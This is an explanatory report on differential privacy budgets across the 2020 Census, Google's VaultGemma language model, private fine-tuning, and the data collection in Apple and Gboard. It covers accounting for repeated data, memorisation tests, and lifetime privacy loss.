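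If balancing accuracy against privacy is a policy decision, the Commerce Secretary had as much right to make it as the committee did. But the order also ruled out a whole class of methods for products as different as a census and a survey of company finances. The department could instead have set a standard of accuracy and let its statisticians find the method that met it with the least risk. The Data Foundation accepts that the boundary between policy and technique is unclear here, and that experts disagree about whether particular methods make data less accurate.

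Among data users, Ruggles comes closest to supporting the order's premise. He told The Center Square that the Bureau had "laughably" exaggerated the danger of swapping. If he is right, the noise protected people from a threat that hardly existed, and even a small loss of accuracy was a waste. But he also said that the Bureau had added so little noise to the 2020 data that they were "virtually unaffected", in which case banning noise can't make the data much more accurate. McCartan, who worked on the 2023 study of the noisy measurements, found that mapmakers who use racial data at a very fine level can magnify the errors from noise, but that other errors in the census are larger at the level of whole districts.

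### Whether openness caused the backlash

The Bureau began adding noise to block totals when it began publishing its settings, so it is hard to tell which change people were reacting to. Desfontaines thinks that differential privacy made an old trade-off impossible to ignore, and that the ban may be a way of pretending it doesn't exist. The officials in Boston, by contrast, discussed the trade-off repeatedly.

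The history of swapping supports the first half of his claim. Swapping distorted counts by race and ethnicity about as much as the new method did, but users could not measure the distortion. The department banned swapping only in 2026, in an order prompted by complaints about the more open method that had replaced it.

However, some of the anger had nothing to do with openness. Alabama would have had reason to object to losing exact block populations even if the Bureau had never published an ε. Openness probably made matters worse in one way, because critics based their opinions on the noisier demonstration files and Alabama based its lawsuit on them.

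Publishing the privacy budget seems to have done little harm. The plaintiffs in Alabama thought it irrelevant, and Ruggles complained in 2021 that it was too high to protect anyone, which is the opposite of the department's complaint. But publishing it did not protect the method either. By 2026, outsiders had used the Bureau's files to measure the noise, the bias from the adjustment and even the errors from swapping, and the department cited none of this work in its order. With noise banned, users will lose detail instead, and the next demonstration data, due in mid-2027, will show how much.

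## VaultGemma: a language model released with its epsilon

Google released VaultGemma on 12 September 2025 with a privacy budget of ε = 2 at a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The language model has 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and anyone who accepts Google's licence can download it. No other AI release comes as close to the Census Bureau's disclosure of 2021. Sinha and colleagues published the budget together with the amount of noise, the size and number of training batches, the privacy unit, and benchmark scores that give some idea of the accuracy lost. They gave no reason for choosing an ε of 2. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, which consist of 13 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, computer code and scientific articles.

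VaultGemma's ε of 2 and the Bureau's 19.61 can't be compared directly to judge which is stricter. The census budget protects a person's whole record, while VaultGemma's protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google also compared each sequence with a blank, which can give half the ε of the Bureau's method of comparing each record with any possible replacement.

### How the training adds noise

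A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. After each batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, which is a list of small corrections, one per parameter, that would have improved the predictions. A correction that depends heavily on one passage can leave a trace of that passage in the model. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, limits the effect of each passage and then hides it in noise. For VaultGemma, the software went through the following steps 100,000 times:

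1. It picks sequences at random, giving each the same small chance of selection, to form a batch of about 518,000. It pads or trims the batch to a fixed size to suit the hardware.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for every sequence in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the software shrinks it to that limit. This is called clipping, and the limit plays the same part as the sensitivity of a census count.
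3. It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise to each of the billion entries. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit. It then divides the result by the batch size.
4. It updates the model with this noisy average. The update is post-processing, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

Accounting software then combines the privacy loss from all 100,000 steps. It assumes the attacker sees every noisy gradient, although Google released only the finished model.

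Much of the privacy protection comes from choosing the sequences in each batch at random. The training data make up about 12.7 billion sequences. If the software drew on all of them, each had about one chance in 24,500 of entering a given batch and entered about four batches on average in the whole run. If an attacker knew that a particular batch contained Jessie's sequence, that step alone would have a μ of 1.6, above the value that Dong, Roth and Su consider borderline. The total ε can be as low as 2 because the attacker doesn't know which batches contained the sequence.

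Large batches matter for accuracy. The noise is a vector with a billion entries, about 19,400 times as long as the clipping limit. The software divides it by 518,000, which reduces its length to about 4% of the longest possible average gradient. With batches of 1,000 sequences, the noise would be 19 times as long as that gradient, and the model would learn very little. Google trained the model on 2,048 of its own chips and needed 64 rounds of calculation for each batch. It also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make larger batches practical, so VaultGemma can process only about 750 words at a time.

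VaultGemma's privacy guarantee does not cover the vocabulary it uses to split text into tokens, just as the census guarantee did not cover the invariants. Google had built this vocabulary of 256,000 entries for earlier models, without differential privacy. Such a vocabulary consists mostly of common fragments, so it probably reveals little about anyone, but ε does not limit what it reveals.

### Repeated documents

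In Google's announcement, Sinha and colleagues explain the guarantee. If a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to provide it.

The software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short documents together into one. It also draws more heavily on some sources than on others, so a document can appear in the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number is below three. Each copy counts as a separate privacy unit.

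As with the records of a family in the census, the ε values of the copies add, so seven copies have an ε of 14. The δ grows faster, because each further copy multiplies the δ accumulated so far by e^ε before adding its own:

δ for seven copies = δ (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^(6ε)) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 188,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

What this allows depends on the attacker's goal. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) shows that differential privacy limits the extraction of a secret only relative to how well someone could have guessed it from everything else, including the rest of the training data. The last column below is for a secret that is very hard to guess, a random ten-digit phone number that appears nowhere else, and an attacker who makes one guess after querying the model.

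| Copies | ε | δ | Highest hit rate for membership, at 1% false alarms | Highest chance of extracting the phone number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55% | 1 in 160 million |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.8% | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Over 99.9999% | 1 in 7,000 |
| 13 | 26 | Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

With seven copies, the guarantee no longer usefully limits membership inference, but it still protects the phone number fairly well. With thirteen or more, δ is greater than 1 and the bound no longer limits anything. A copy split across two sequences counts as two units, so even seven copies could count as fourteen and pass that threshold.

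These are upper limits, and the true privacy loss is probably much smaller. Che and colleagues prove that when δ is zero, the usual rule of multiplying ε by the number of copies overstates how much a model can memorise. In VaultGemma's training, each copy probably entered only about four of the 100,000 batches, so two copies were seldom in the same batch. As with the census, a single pair of ε and δ leaves out most of this detail, and a measure such as μ could give a tighter limit.

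Most people who download VaultGemma will see only the model card, a short page of documentation. Google gives ε and δ on the card and describes the privacy unit as a single training example, but doesn't mention that an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens or that some documents are repeated. Someone who takes "example" to mean a document or a person will think the protection is stronger than it is.

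### Secrets that several people write about

Repetition is harder to count when different people describe the same thing in their own words. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) imagine that Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce, and Bob then texts Charlie about it. If a developer deletes everything Alice wrote, the news remains in Bob's messages. Even if the developer deletes her whole conversation with Bob, the news remains in Bob's conversation with Charlie, which Alice took no part in.

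The same applies to the three neighbours if they describe Jessie's illness in separate posts. The posts will usually end up in three different sequences, so the ε for what they reveal together is 6. An attacker who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Jessie was ill could become 99.8% sure. No software could reliably correct for this by counting the posts, because it would have to recognise that all three concern the same person and secret.

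Brown and colleagues argue that a fact known to many people can need as much protection as one known to few. Their example is the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing their findings. If a model had been trained on the journalists' emails, its training data would have contained the same names many times, but the repetition would not have made the names of suspects and sources any less secret.

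A larger privacy unit would help with part of the problem. Sinha and colleagues accept that protecting all of a user's text would be better wherever a developer can tell who wrote what, which is usually not possible for web pages. This would protect someone's search history, or a secret that one author repeats in many posts, but not Alice, whose secret is in other people's text. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train public models only on text whose authors meant it for the public. This rule would exclude much of the web, since people post things by accident, for a small audience, or to expose someone else. A developer could follow the rule and also publish an ε, because the rule concerns only the choice of data.

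### What the noise cost in capability

Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, easier (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
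| Science questions, harder (ARC-C) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Everyday physical tasks (PIQA) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

They sum this up as a gap of about five years between private and ordinary training. On the harder science questions, VaultGemma scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-2's score on that test is higher than even Gemma 3's, which may be an error.

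The table does not isolate the effect of privacy on performance. Gemma 3 has a later design and training recipe than VaultGemma, which Google based on Gemma 2. GPT-2 is 50% larger than VaultGemma and was trained on older data. A controlled comparison would need a second VaultGemma with the same size, data and recipe but no clipping or noise, and Sinha and colleagues report no such model. The Census Bureau's demonstration files came much closer to a controlled comparison.

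Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added Gemma 2 2B to the comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. That model shares VaultGemma's training data but is twice the size. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another model then split the text into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

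| Share of claims that the article supports | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43% | 49% | 52% | 28% |
| Articles on science | 40% | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| Randomly chosen older articles | 22% | 29% | 27% | 18% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, even though the articles postdate GPT-2's release and were probably in VaultGemma's training data. Gemma 3 1B beats VaultGemma at the same size, and Gemma 2 2B beats it with the same data, so neither size nor data alone is likely to explain the gap. The comparison still cannot separate the effect of the noise from the combined effect of a smaller model and an older training recipe.

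The loss of factual knowledge is expected, given the guarantee. DP-SGD treats an obscure fact about a malaria drug the same way as a private fact about Jessie, so it suppresses both if they occur in only a few sequences. In Google's table, VaultGemma also trails Gemma 3 by the most on general knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues found that privately fine-tuned models spread their predictions over more candidate words, which they suggest is why these models state false facts instead of leaving facts out.

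They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. At an ε of 13 or below, it failed to learn even the facts it saw 900 times. That threshold does not apply to VaultGemma, which trained on much more text in far larger batches, but the experiment shows how often a fact may need to be repeated before a model can learn it despite the noise.

### What a larger private model would need

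Before training VaultGemma, Google's researchers worked out how the best size for a private model depends on the available computing power, data and privacy budget. McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise and fitted curves to the results (*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, 2025). Sinha and colleagues then refined the method and predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%.

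The main finding is that a private model should be much smaller than an ordinary one trained with the same computing power. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters under differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. Ordinary training needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter, while private training at an ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter.

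Extra computing power also stops helping sooner in private training. For data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, McKenna and colleagues found little benefit beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model has 114 million parameters. Improving on that model requires data from more people or a larger privacy budget. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take 10²³ operations, data from a billion people and an ε of about 10. Without privacy, a comparable number of examples, about 2 billion, would suit a model with 20 billion parameters.

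VaultGemma reached the same size with an ε of only 2, using about 3 × 10²³ operations, counted the same way. This was possible partly because its privacy unit, a sequence, is so small. Its 12.7 billion sequences outnumber the people on Earth, and the noise needed for a given ε does less harm as the number of units grows. A developer protecting each person instead of each sequence would have fewer units, and would have to accept a smaller model, a larger ε or worse results.

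The scaling laws give only a rough estimate of the computation needed to train a much larger model privately. McKenna and colleagues calculate that private models should be 10 to 50 times smaller than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. If that ratio held at 100 billion parameters, private training would take between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁷ operations, roughly 400 to 10,000 times as many as VaultGemma took. This extrapolates far beyond the model sizes they tested and assumes that the developer could find enough data.

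Better software can reduce some of the memory and computation that private training needs. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient, while DP-SGD has to measure every sequence's gradient separately, which takes memory that grows quickly with the length of the text and the width of the model. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and Gupta, 2026) reduces the memory and computation by estimating the length of each gradient from random samples. In tests on a billion-parameter model from Meta, the results were as good as with exact measurement. With such software, private training still needs the extra people or text that the scaling laws predict.

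### Whether VaultGemma repeats its training text

Sinha and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training text and could reproduce it. They took about a million passages spread evenly across the sources of the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its continuation with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of them, either exactly or with up to 10% of the tokens changed. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. If VaultGemma could reproduce more than about three in every million training passages, a sample of this size would probably have included at least one of them.

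*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a very different result from testing passages that a model was likely to memorise. The researchers used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. The first 50 tokens of each passage have only one continuation in the Pile, and the researchers excluded continuations that merely repeat themselves or those 50 tokens.

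| Model | Exact, one attempt | Nearly exact, one attempt | Exact, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not given |

"Nearly exact" again means that less than 10% of the tokens changed. VaultGemma's exact rate is about 30% below that of Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data. Gemma 2 2B is larger, and larger models memorise more, so size may explain some of the difference. Llama 3.2 1B, which is the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data, had almost the same rate as Gemma 2 2B.

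The two tests are consistent with each other and with the guarantee. A guarantee for single sequences protects rare passages, and most passages in an even sample of web text are rare. A passage that occurs in five documents, each sampled up to seven times, could be in 35 sequences, well above the thirteen at which the formal limit disappears. The result of Che and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If 34 other copies make a passage easy to predict, the guarantee for the remaining copy does not prevent the model from reproducing it.

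In one of Diwan's examples, VaultGemma completed a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that identifies a file, from its first half. The second half has about 10²⁴ possible values, so the model cannot have produced it by chance. If the hash had appeared in seven training sequences, the probability of this completion would be at most about 2 in 100,000. If VaultGemma learned the hash in training, the hash almost certainly appeared in more than seven sequences.

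Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that it did, because they took their passages from the Pile and Google has not released VaultGemma's training data for comparison. Text that is common in the Pile is likely to be common on the web, but a language model can sometimes complete a passage it never saw, particularly one with a predictable ending. Such completions may account for some of the 7.6%, but they are very unlikely to explain the hash.

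The two results also limit how common such text can have been in Google's sample. If more than about one passage in 25,000 had been the kind that VaultGemma completes 7.6% of the time, Google would probably have found an example in its test. The result of zero would be much easier to interpret if Sinha and colleagues had reported how often their sampled passages recurred in the training data.

Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal information with prompts such as ones asking the model to complete someone's phone number or email address. In 2 of 200 queries, they could match the output to a real person through a web search. This is weak evidence of memorisation, as they acknowledge. Their six templates and ten first names allowed at most 60 different queries, and repeating a query added no information because the model always gave its most likely answer. They also did not test a model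 that had never seen the data, and such a model might have produced a few correct details by chance.

The table shows that an attacker who can try five times succeeds more often than one who tries once, because each try is another chance to extract what the model contains. The extra tries do not raise ε, since the model is already trained and each query is post-processing.

### Private fine-tuning of a public model

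Most developers who use differential privacy avoid private pretraining. They take a model already trained on web data without DP-SGD, and apply DP-SGD only when they fine-tune the model or train it further on a smaller private dataset. Because the model has already learned the language, the noise harms its performance less.

Training first on public data without privacy protection can make a model much more accurate. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example from ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. A model trained only on ImageNet, with an ε of 8, was right 39% of the time. A model trained first on 4 billion web images without privacy protection, and then on ImageNet with an ε of 1, was right 87% of the time, about as often as the best model trained on ImageNet without privacy.

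Tramèr and colleagues object to calling the second model private. Its ε covers the ImageNet pictures but doesn't protect the people in the 4 billion web images. A language model built this way can still output someone's phone number from its pretraining data. If that person asks, "if this model is private, why was my data leaked?", the developer can only reply that the data were not part of the dataset it chose to protect. In the extreme case, a developer that uses the web-trained model without fine-tuning can report an ε of zero for its customers' data, even if the model reveals other people's data.

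They add that such replies could weaken trust in differential privacy where it matters more, such as with census data. They also doubt that the impressive results will carry over to the most sensitive uses. Every kind of object in one popular "private" test set also appears in the "public" data that researchers use for pretraining, whereas medical records are very different from web data.

This objection is about how a model is described more than about the mathematics. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes with DP-SGD gives those patients a real guarantee, and an announcement that named the dataset the ε covers would not mislead anyone. But naming the dataset would not help people whose details the model had already learned from the web. Sinha and colleagues cite the argument as a reason for training VaultGemma privately from the start. A developer that fine-tuned VaultGemma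 with DP-SGD could publish two budgets, one for Google's training sequences and one for its own data.

Privacy protection also reduces accuracy in fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on recent Wikipedia articles about AI. Without privacy protection, the share of supported claims rose from 33% to 38%. With an ε of 16 it rose only to 34%, and with an ε of 8 it was 32%, so the model seems to have learned nothing useful about the new topics.

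But the protection can be much better than the formal limit suggests. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times, and then gave the model the words that came before each one. The table shows how many copies it took before a model revealed at least half of them.

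| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping without noise | DP-SGD with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

With DP-SGD, none of the four models revealed an address or number, even at 50 copies. The simple group bound for 50 copies is an ε of 250, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, so the noise protected the data far better than the bound guaranteed. Stronger attacks might still succeed. VaultGemma's resistance to ordinary fine-tuning may come from its private pretraining, or it may be a weaker model that learns less from the same data. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

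Most work published in 2026 has applied differential privacy during fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to a model that suggests code to programmers. In his June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that want to protect their own fine-tuning data. No larger language model with fully private pretraining seems to have followed VaultGemma, and Noor and colleagues were still using it as their privately pretrained model in November 2026.

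## Apple and Gboard: budgets for data that keep coming in

Phones and laptops produce new data every day, whereas the Census Bureau collects one set of answers from each household every ten years, and Google fixed VaultGemma's training text before training began. Since 2016, Apple has collected noisy reports from its devices on things like which emoji people type. Google trains the language models in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, on what people write. Both companies have published budgets for single reports or single models, but neither has published a limit for the whole time someone uses the product.

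### Noise added on the device

The Bureau held everyone's recorded answers and added noise to the totals. Under local differential privacy, each device adds noise to its own data before sending it, so the company never receives the true data. Respondents in the coin-tossing survey of 1965 likewise randomised their own answers.

Apple's *Learning with privacy at scale*, from 2017, describes how a device reports a website that uses too much power in Safari, Apple's browser:

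1. The device picks one of 1,024 mathematical functions at random and uses it to turn the web address into a position on a list of 32,768.
2. It spreads this information over 32,768 plus and minus signs, then picks one sign at random.
3. It reverses that sign with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 1.8% at Apple's ε of 4. It sends Apple the result and a note of which function and which sign it picked.

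About half of all websites would produce the same sign, so one report is weak evidence of which site the person visited. Apple's servers combine the signs from many devices to estimate how often each of 250,000 sites causes trouble.

Adding noise on every device reduces accuracy far more than adding it once to the total. If a million phones each report one yes-or-no fact at ε = 1, the estimated number of yeses is typically off by about 960. If a trusted server received the true answers and added Laplace noise to the total at the same ε, the result would typically be off by 1.4. Raising ε to 4 cuts the error from on-device noise to about 140, which gives a company using this method a strong reason to choose a large ε.

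### The budget that Apple had not stated

Apple announced its use of differential privacy in June 2016 without giving ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found it by decompiling the software, running it under a debugger and reading its settings files, which listed an ε for each kind of data and a daily allowance of reports. When they changed the listed ε, the noise changed too, which confirmed that the software used these values for emoji and new words.

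Each report had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in academic work. The daily total was much higher:

| Kind of data | ε per report | Reports per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet report links into apps, so their actual limit was 6 a day. The iPhones the researchers examined ran slightly older settings, with one new word a day, and could reach 14. A test version of the next iPhone software allowed at least 29 more.

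The software renewed the allowance every day and carried over any unused part, so nothing capped the total over a device's life. An iPhone that used its full ε of 14 a day would reach 5,110 in a year. One emoji report a day at ε = 1 adds up to 365 in a year, and the tighter ρ accounting used for the census, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, lowers that only to about 312. A lifetime cap was possible, because Google's system for collecting data from its Chrome browser had one. Wired put that cap at 8 or 9, citing Google's analysis.

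These totals are worst-case limits, but repeated reports can quickly cancel out the noise. If Jessie's phone reported the same yes-or-no fact every day at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time, each report would be true 73% of the time. Anyone who linked 31 of her reports and took the majority answer would be right 99.7% of the time.

### Apple's reply

9to5Mac reported that Apple accused the researchers of a fundamental misunderstanding. The researchers had added the ε values for different kinds of data, which assumes that someone can link those data to one user. Apple said it discarded IP addresses, did not link the data and built no profiles of people over time. It also pointed out that users had to opt in.

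The reply has some force, because if Apple discards every link between Jessie's reports, nobody who later obtains the data can take the majority of her 31 answers. But that protection depends on Apple's conduct, not on the noise. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, told Wired that Apple could change its other safeguards without users' knowledge, whereas differential privacy should hold no matter how the collector behaves. Her team had not settled how much removing identifiers reduces the privacy loss.

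Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, called an ε of 14 per day "relatively pointless". He imagined a phone that reports a one-in-a-million medical condition at that ε. After one day, analysts would be about 50% sure that the owner had the condition, and after two days they would be almost certain. His arithmetic is correct, but he assigned the whole day's budget to one medical fact, whereas the 14 covered words, emoji, links and searches. In the Mac settings that Tang and colleagues found, health reports had a separate allowance of ε = 2 per week, so they would take seven weeks to reach 14.

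Researchers at Imperial College London later modelled an attack on repeated reports (Brogan, *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed*). The attack combined one person's noisy records to infer the skin tone they preferred for emoji, or their politics from the news sites they visited. It worked best on people who read a lot of news, mostly from one political side. Apple's measures would in theory weaken the attack, but Andrea Gadotti, who led the study, objected that they work only if users trust Apple to enforce them.

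### What Apple publishes now

Apple published its own figures after the 2017 study. Apple's *Differential Privacy*, an overview for users, gives these limits:

| Feature | ε per report | Reports per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word suggestions | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Search hints | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Emoji | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Types of health data edited | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safari sites that drain power | 4 | 2 | 8 |
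| Safari video autoplay | 4 | 2 | 8 |

If each feature has its own allowance, the total ε is 38 a day, more than double the 16 that outsiders had found. Apple had added features, but it had also raised the ε of an emoji report from 1 to 4. The overview gives no total across features or days. Apple keeps the data for up to 18 months. A device that sent every permitted report over that period would reach a total ε of about 20,800. Access Now observed that Apple's document did not refute the main finding, that the privacy loss has no limit in the long run.

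In April 2025, Apple described how it uses the method to improve its AI features, including Genmoji, which draws a new emoji from a typed description. Apple randomly selects devices whose owners share analytics and checks whether a certain fragment of a description has appeared on them. Each device sends back either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

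Whole emails are too long for this approach. Instead, Apple has a language model write artificial emails on many topics, such as an invitation to play tennis, and sends numerical summaries of them to a small number of devices. Each device compares these with a sample of its owner's recent emails, which stay on the device, and sends back a noisy report of which artificial email is closest. Apple then uses the artificial emails reported most often to make data for training or testing features such as email summaries.

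The post gives no ε, δ or daily limit. The threshold of "hundreds of people" describes which terms Apple can discover, not how much one report reveals about its sender. Figures exist for at least one other feature, the choice of key photos in Apple's Photos app, for which *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) lists an ε of 1 at a δ of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

### Gboard's guarantee for a whole device

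Google stated its budget from the start. Google Research's *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) announced a Spanish next-word model with a ρ of 0.81. To Google's knowledge, this was the first neural network in a product to be trained directly on users' data with a formal privacy guarantee. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported budgets for about twenty more models and a rule that all future Gboard language models must have a privacy budget.

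These models learn by federated learning, in which the typing data stay on the phones:

1. The server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and have a suitable connection.
2. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing, calculates the resulting change to the model, shrinks that change to a fixed limit if necessary, and sends it back.
3. The server combines the changes and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of seven times the limit.
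4. A timer stops each phone from taking part again for two to six days.

Google repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. It cannot rely on random selection as it did for VaultGemma, because only some phones are charging at any time. Gboard's method instead adds noise to the running total of all the changes and limits how often each phone takes part.

The limit in step 2 applies to the phone's whole contribution, so the privacy unit is a device. If Jessie mentions her illness in a thousand messages on one phone, the guarantee covers all of them together, whereas VaultGemma's covers one sequence at a time. If she types on two phones, her ρ can be up to four times as large. Unlike Apple's users, she has to trust the server to add the noise. For two models, Google used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many phones' changes.

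Xu and colleagues published ρ for each model. The ranking models in the last column reorder candidate words as someone types.

| Language and country | Phones (millions, estimated) | ρ, next-word model | ρ, ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 | 1.86 | 0.99 |
| English, UK | 2.38 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| French, France | 2.79 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| German, Germany | 3.24 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
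| Italian, Italy | 3.32 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Spanish, Argentina | 4.09 | 0.84 | Not given |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 | 0.35 (0.52 with secure aggregation) | 0.89 |
| Russian, Russia | 6.63 | Not given | 0.32 |
| English, India | 7.72 | 1.14 | Not given |
| Spanish, Mexico | 9.96 | 0.64 | Not given |
| English, US | 13 | 1.31 (0.25 with secure aggregation) | Not given |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 | 0.45 | Not given |

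All these models had the same noise setting. Their budgets differ mainly because phones in small populations have to take part in training more often. A phone in Portugal could join up to eight rounds of next-word training, while a phone in Brazil could join only three, even though the Brazilian model trained for almost seven times as many rounds. People in smaller language groups therefore tend to get weaker protection.

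At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest ρ in the table, 0.25, converts to an ε of 4.49, and the largest, 1.86, converts to 13.69. *Making ML models differentially private* (Ponomareva and Kurakin, 2023) calls the guarantee strong when ε is at most 1 and reasonable when it is at most 10. Above 10, it advises developers not to treat the guarantee alone as enough evidence that a model protects its users.

Xu and colleagues point out that every Gboard model has a smaller ρ than the 2020 Census. But they calculate ρ by comparing a phone's contribution with a blank, whereas the Bureau compares one record with another that replaces it. Under the Bureau's convention, Gboard's ρ could be up to four times as large, so only models with a reported ρ of about 0.66 or below would be certain to stay under the Bureau's 2.63.

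In September 2026, Google reported a new training system in which phones encrypt their typing data and upload it once (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). The training program runs on Google's servers inside protected hardware that hides the data from the operator, and outsiders can read the program in a public log. Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can space out each phone's turns. During 5,000 rounds of training an English model, each phone took part at most three times, compared with eight under the old system.

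The new English model has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the one in use. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5, respectively. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and the rate of corrections did not noticeably change. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

### Retraining on the same users

Each Gboard budget covers a single training run. It leaves out the experiments Google used to tune its settings, and it starts from zero for each new model, even though a phone's privacy losses add up across models. The second Spanish model reduced ρ from 0.81 to 0.35, but a phone that contributed fully to both models has a total ρ of 1.16. Losses also add up across models for different features. In Portugal, the next-word and ranking models together allow a ρ of 2.85, more than the Bureau's 2.63.

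Consider a keyboard maker that trains a new model every year for twelve years, each at ρ = 0.5, and a phone owner who contributes to all of them. The total ρ is 12 × 0.5 = 6. With Bun and Steinke's formula at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, that converts to

ε = 6 + 2√(6 × ln 10¹⁰) = 6 + 2√(6 × 23.03) ≈ 29.5

| | One model | Twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.5 | 6 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.3 | 29.5 |
| Attacker's hit rate at 1% false alarms, Gaussian noise | 9% | 87% |

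Adding the twelve ε values would give about 87, a large overstatement that accounting in ρ avoids. Even so, each model has a reasonable guarantee, but their combined guarantee hardly limits an attacker who sees them all. To keep the total ρ at 0.5 over twelve years, the company would need a ρ of about 0.04 for each model, with noise 3.5 times as large. It would also have to decide in advance how many models it would ever train.

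How much of this total applies to Jessie depends on what she wants to hide. If she typed a secret in only one year, and each year's model used only that year's typing, the secret is exposed to a single run at ρ = 0.5. A chronic illness that she writes about every year could influence all twelve models, so the full total of 6 applies to it.

Faster training makes frequent updates easier. If Google used its new system to train the English model three times as often, the total ρ would be 3 × 0.215, or 0.645, almost exactly the ρ of the single model that those three would replace.

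### What users can learn about their own loss

| | Apple's device reports | Gboard's language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who first revealed the budget | Outside researchers | Google |
| What one unit covers | One event, such as typing an emoji | Everything one device contributes |
| Period covered | One report, with a daily limit on reports | One training run |
| Published lifetime limit | None | None |

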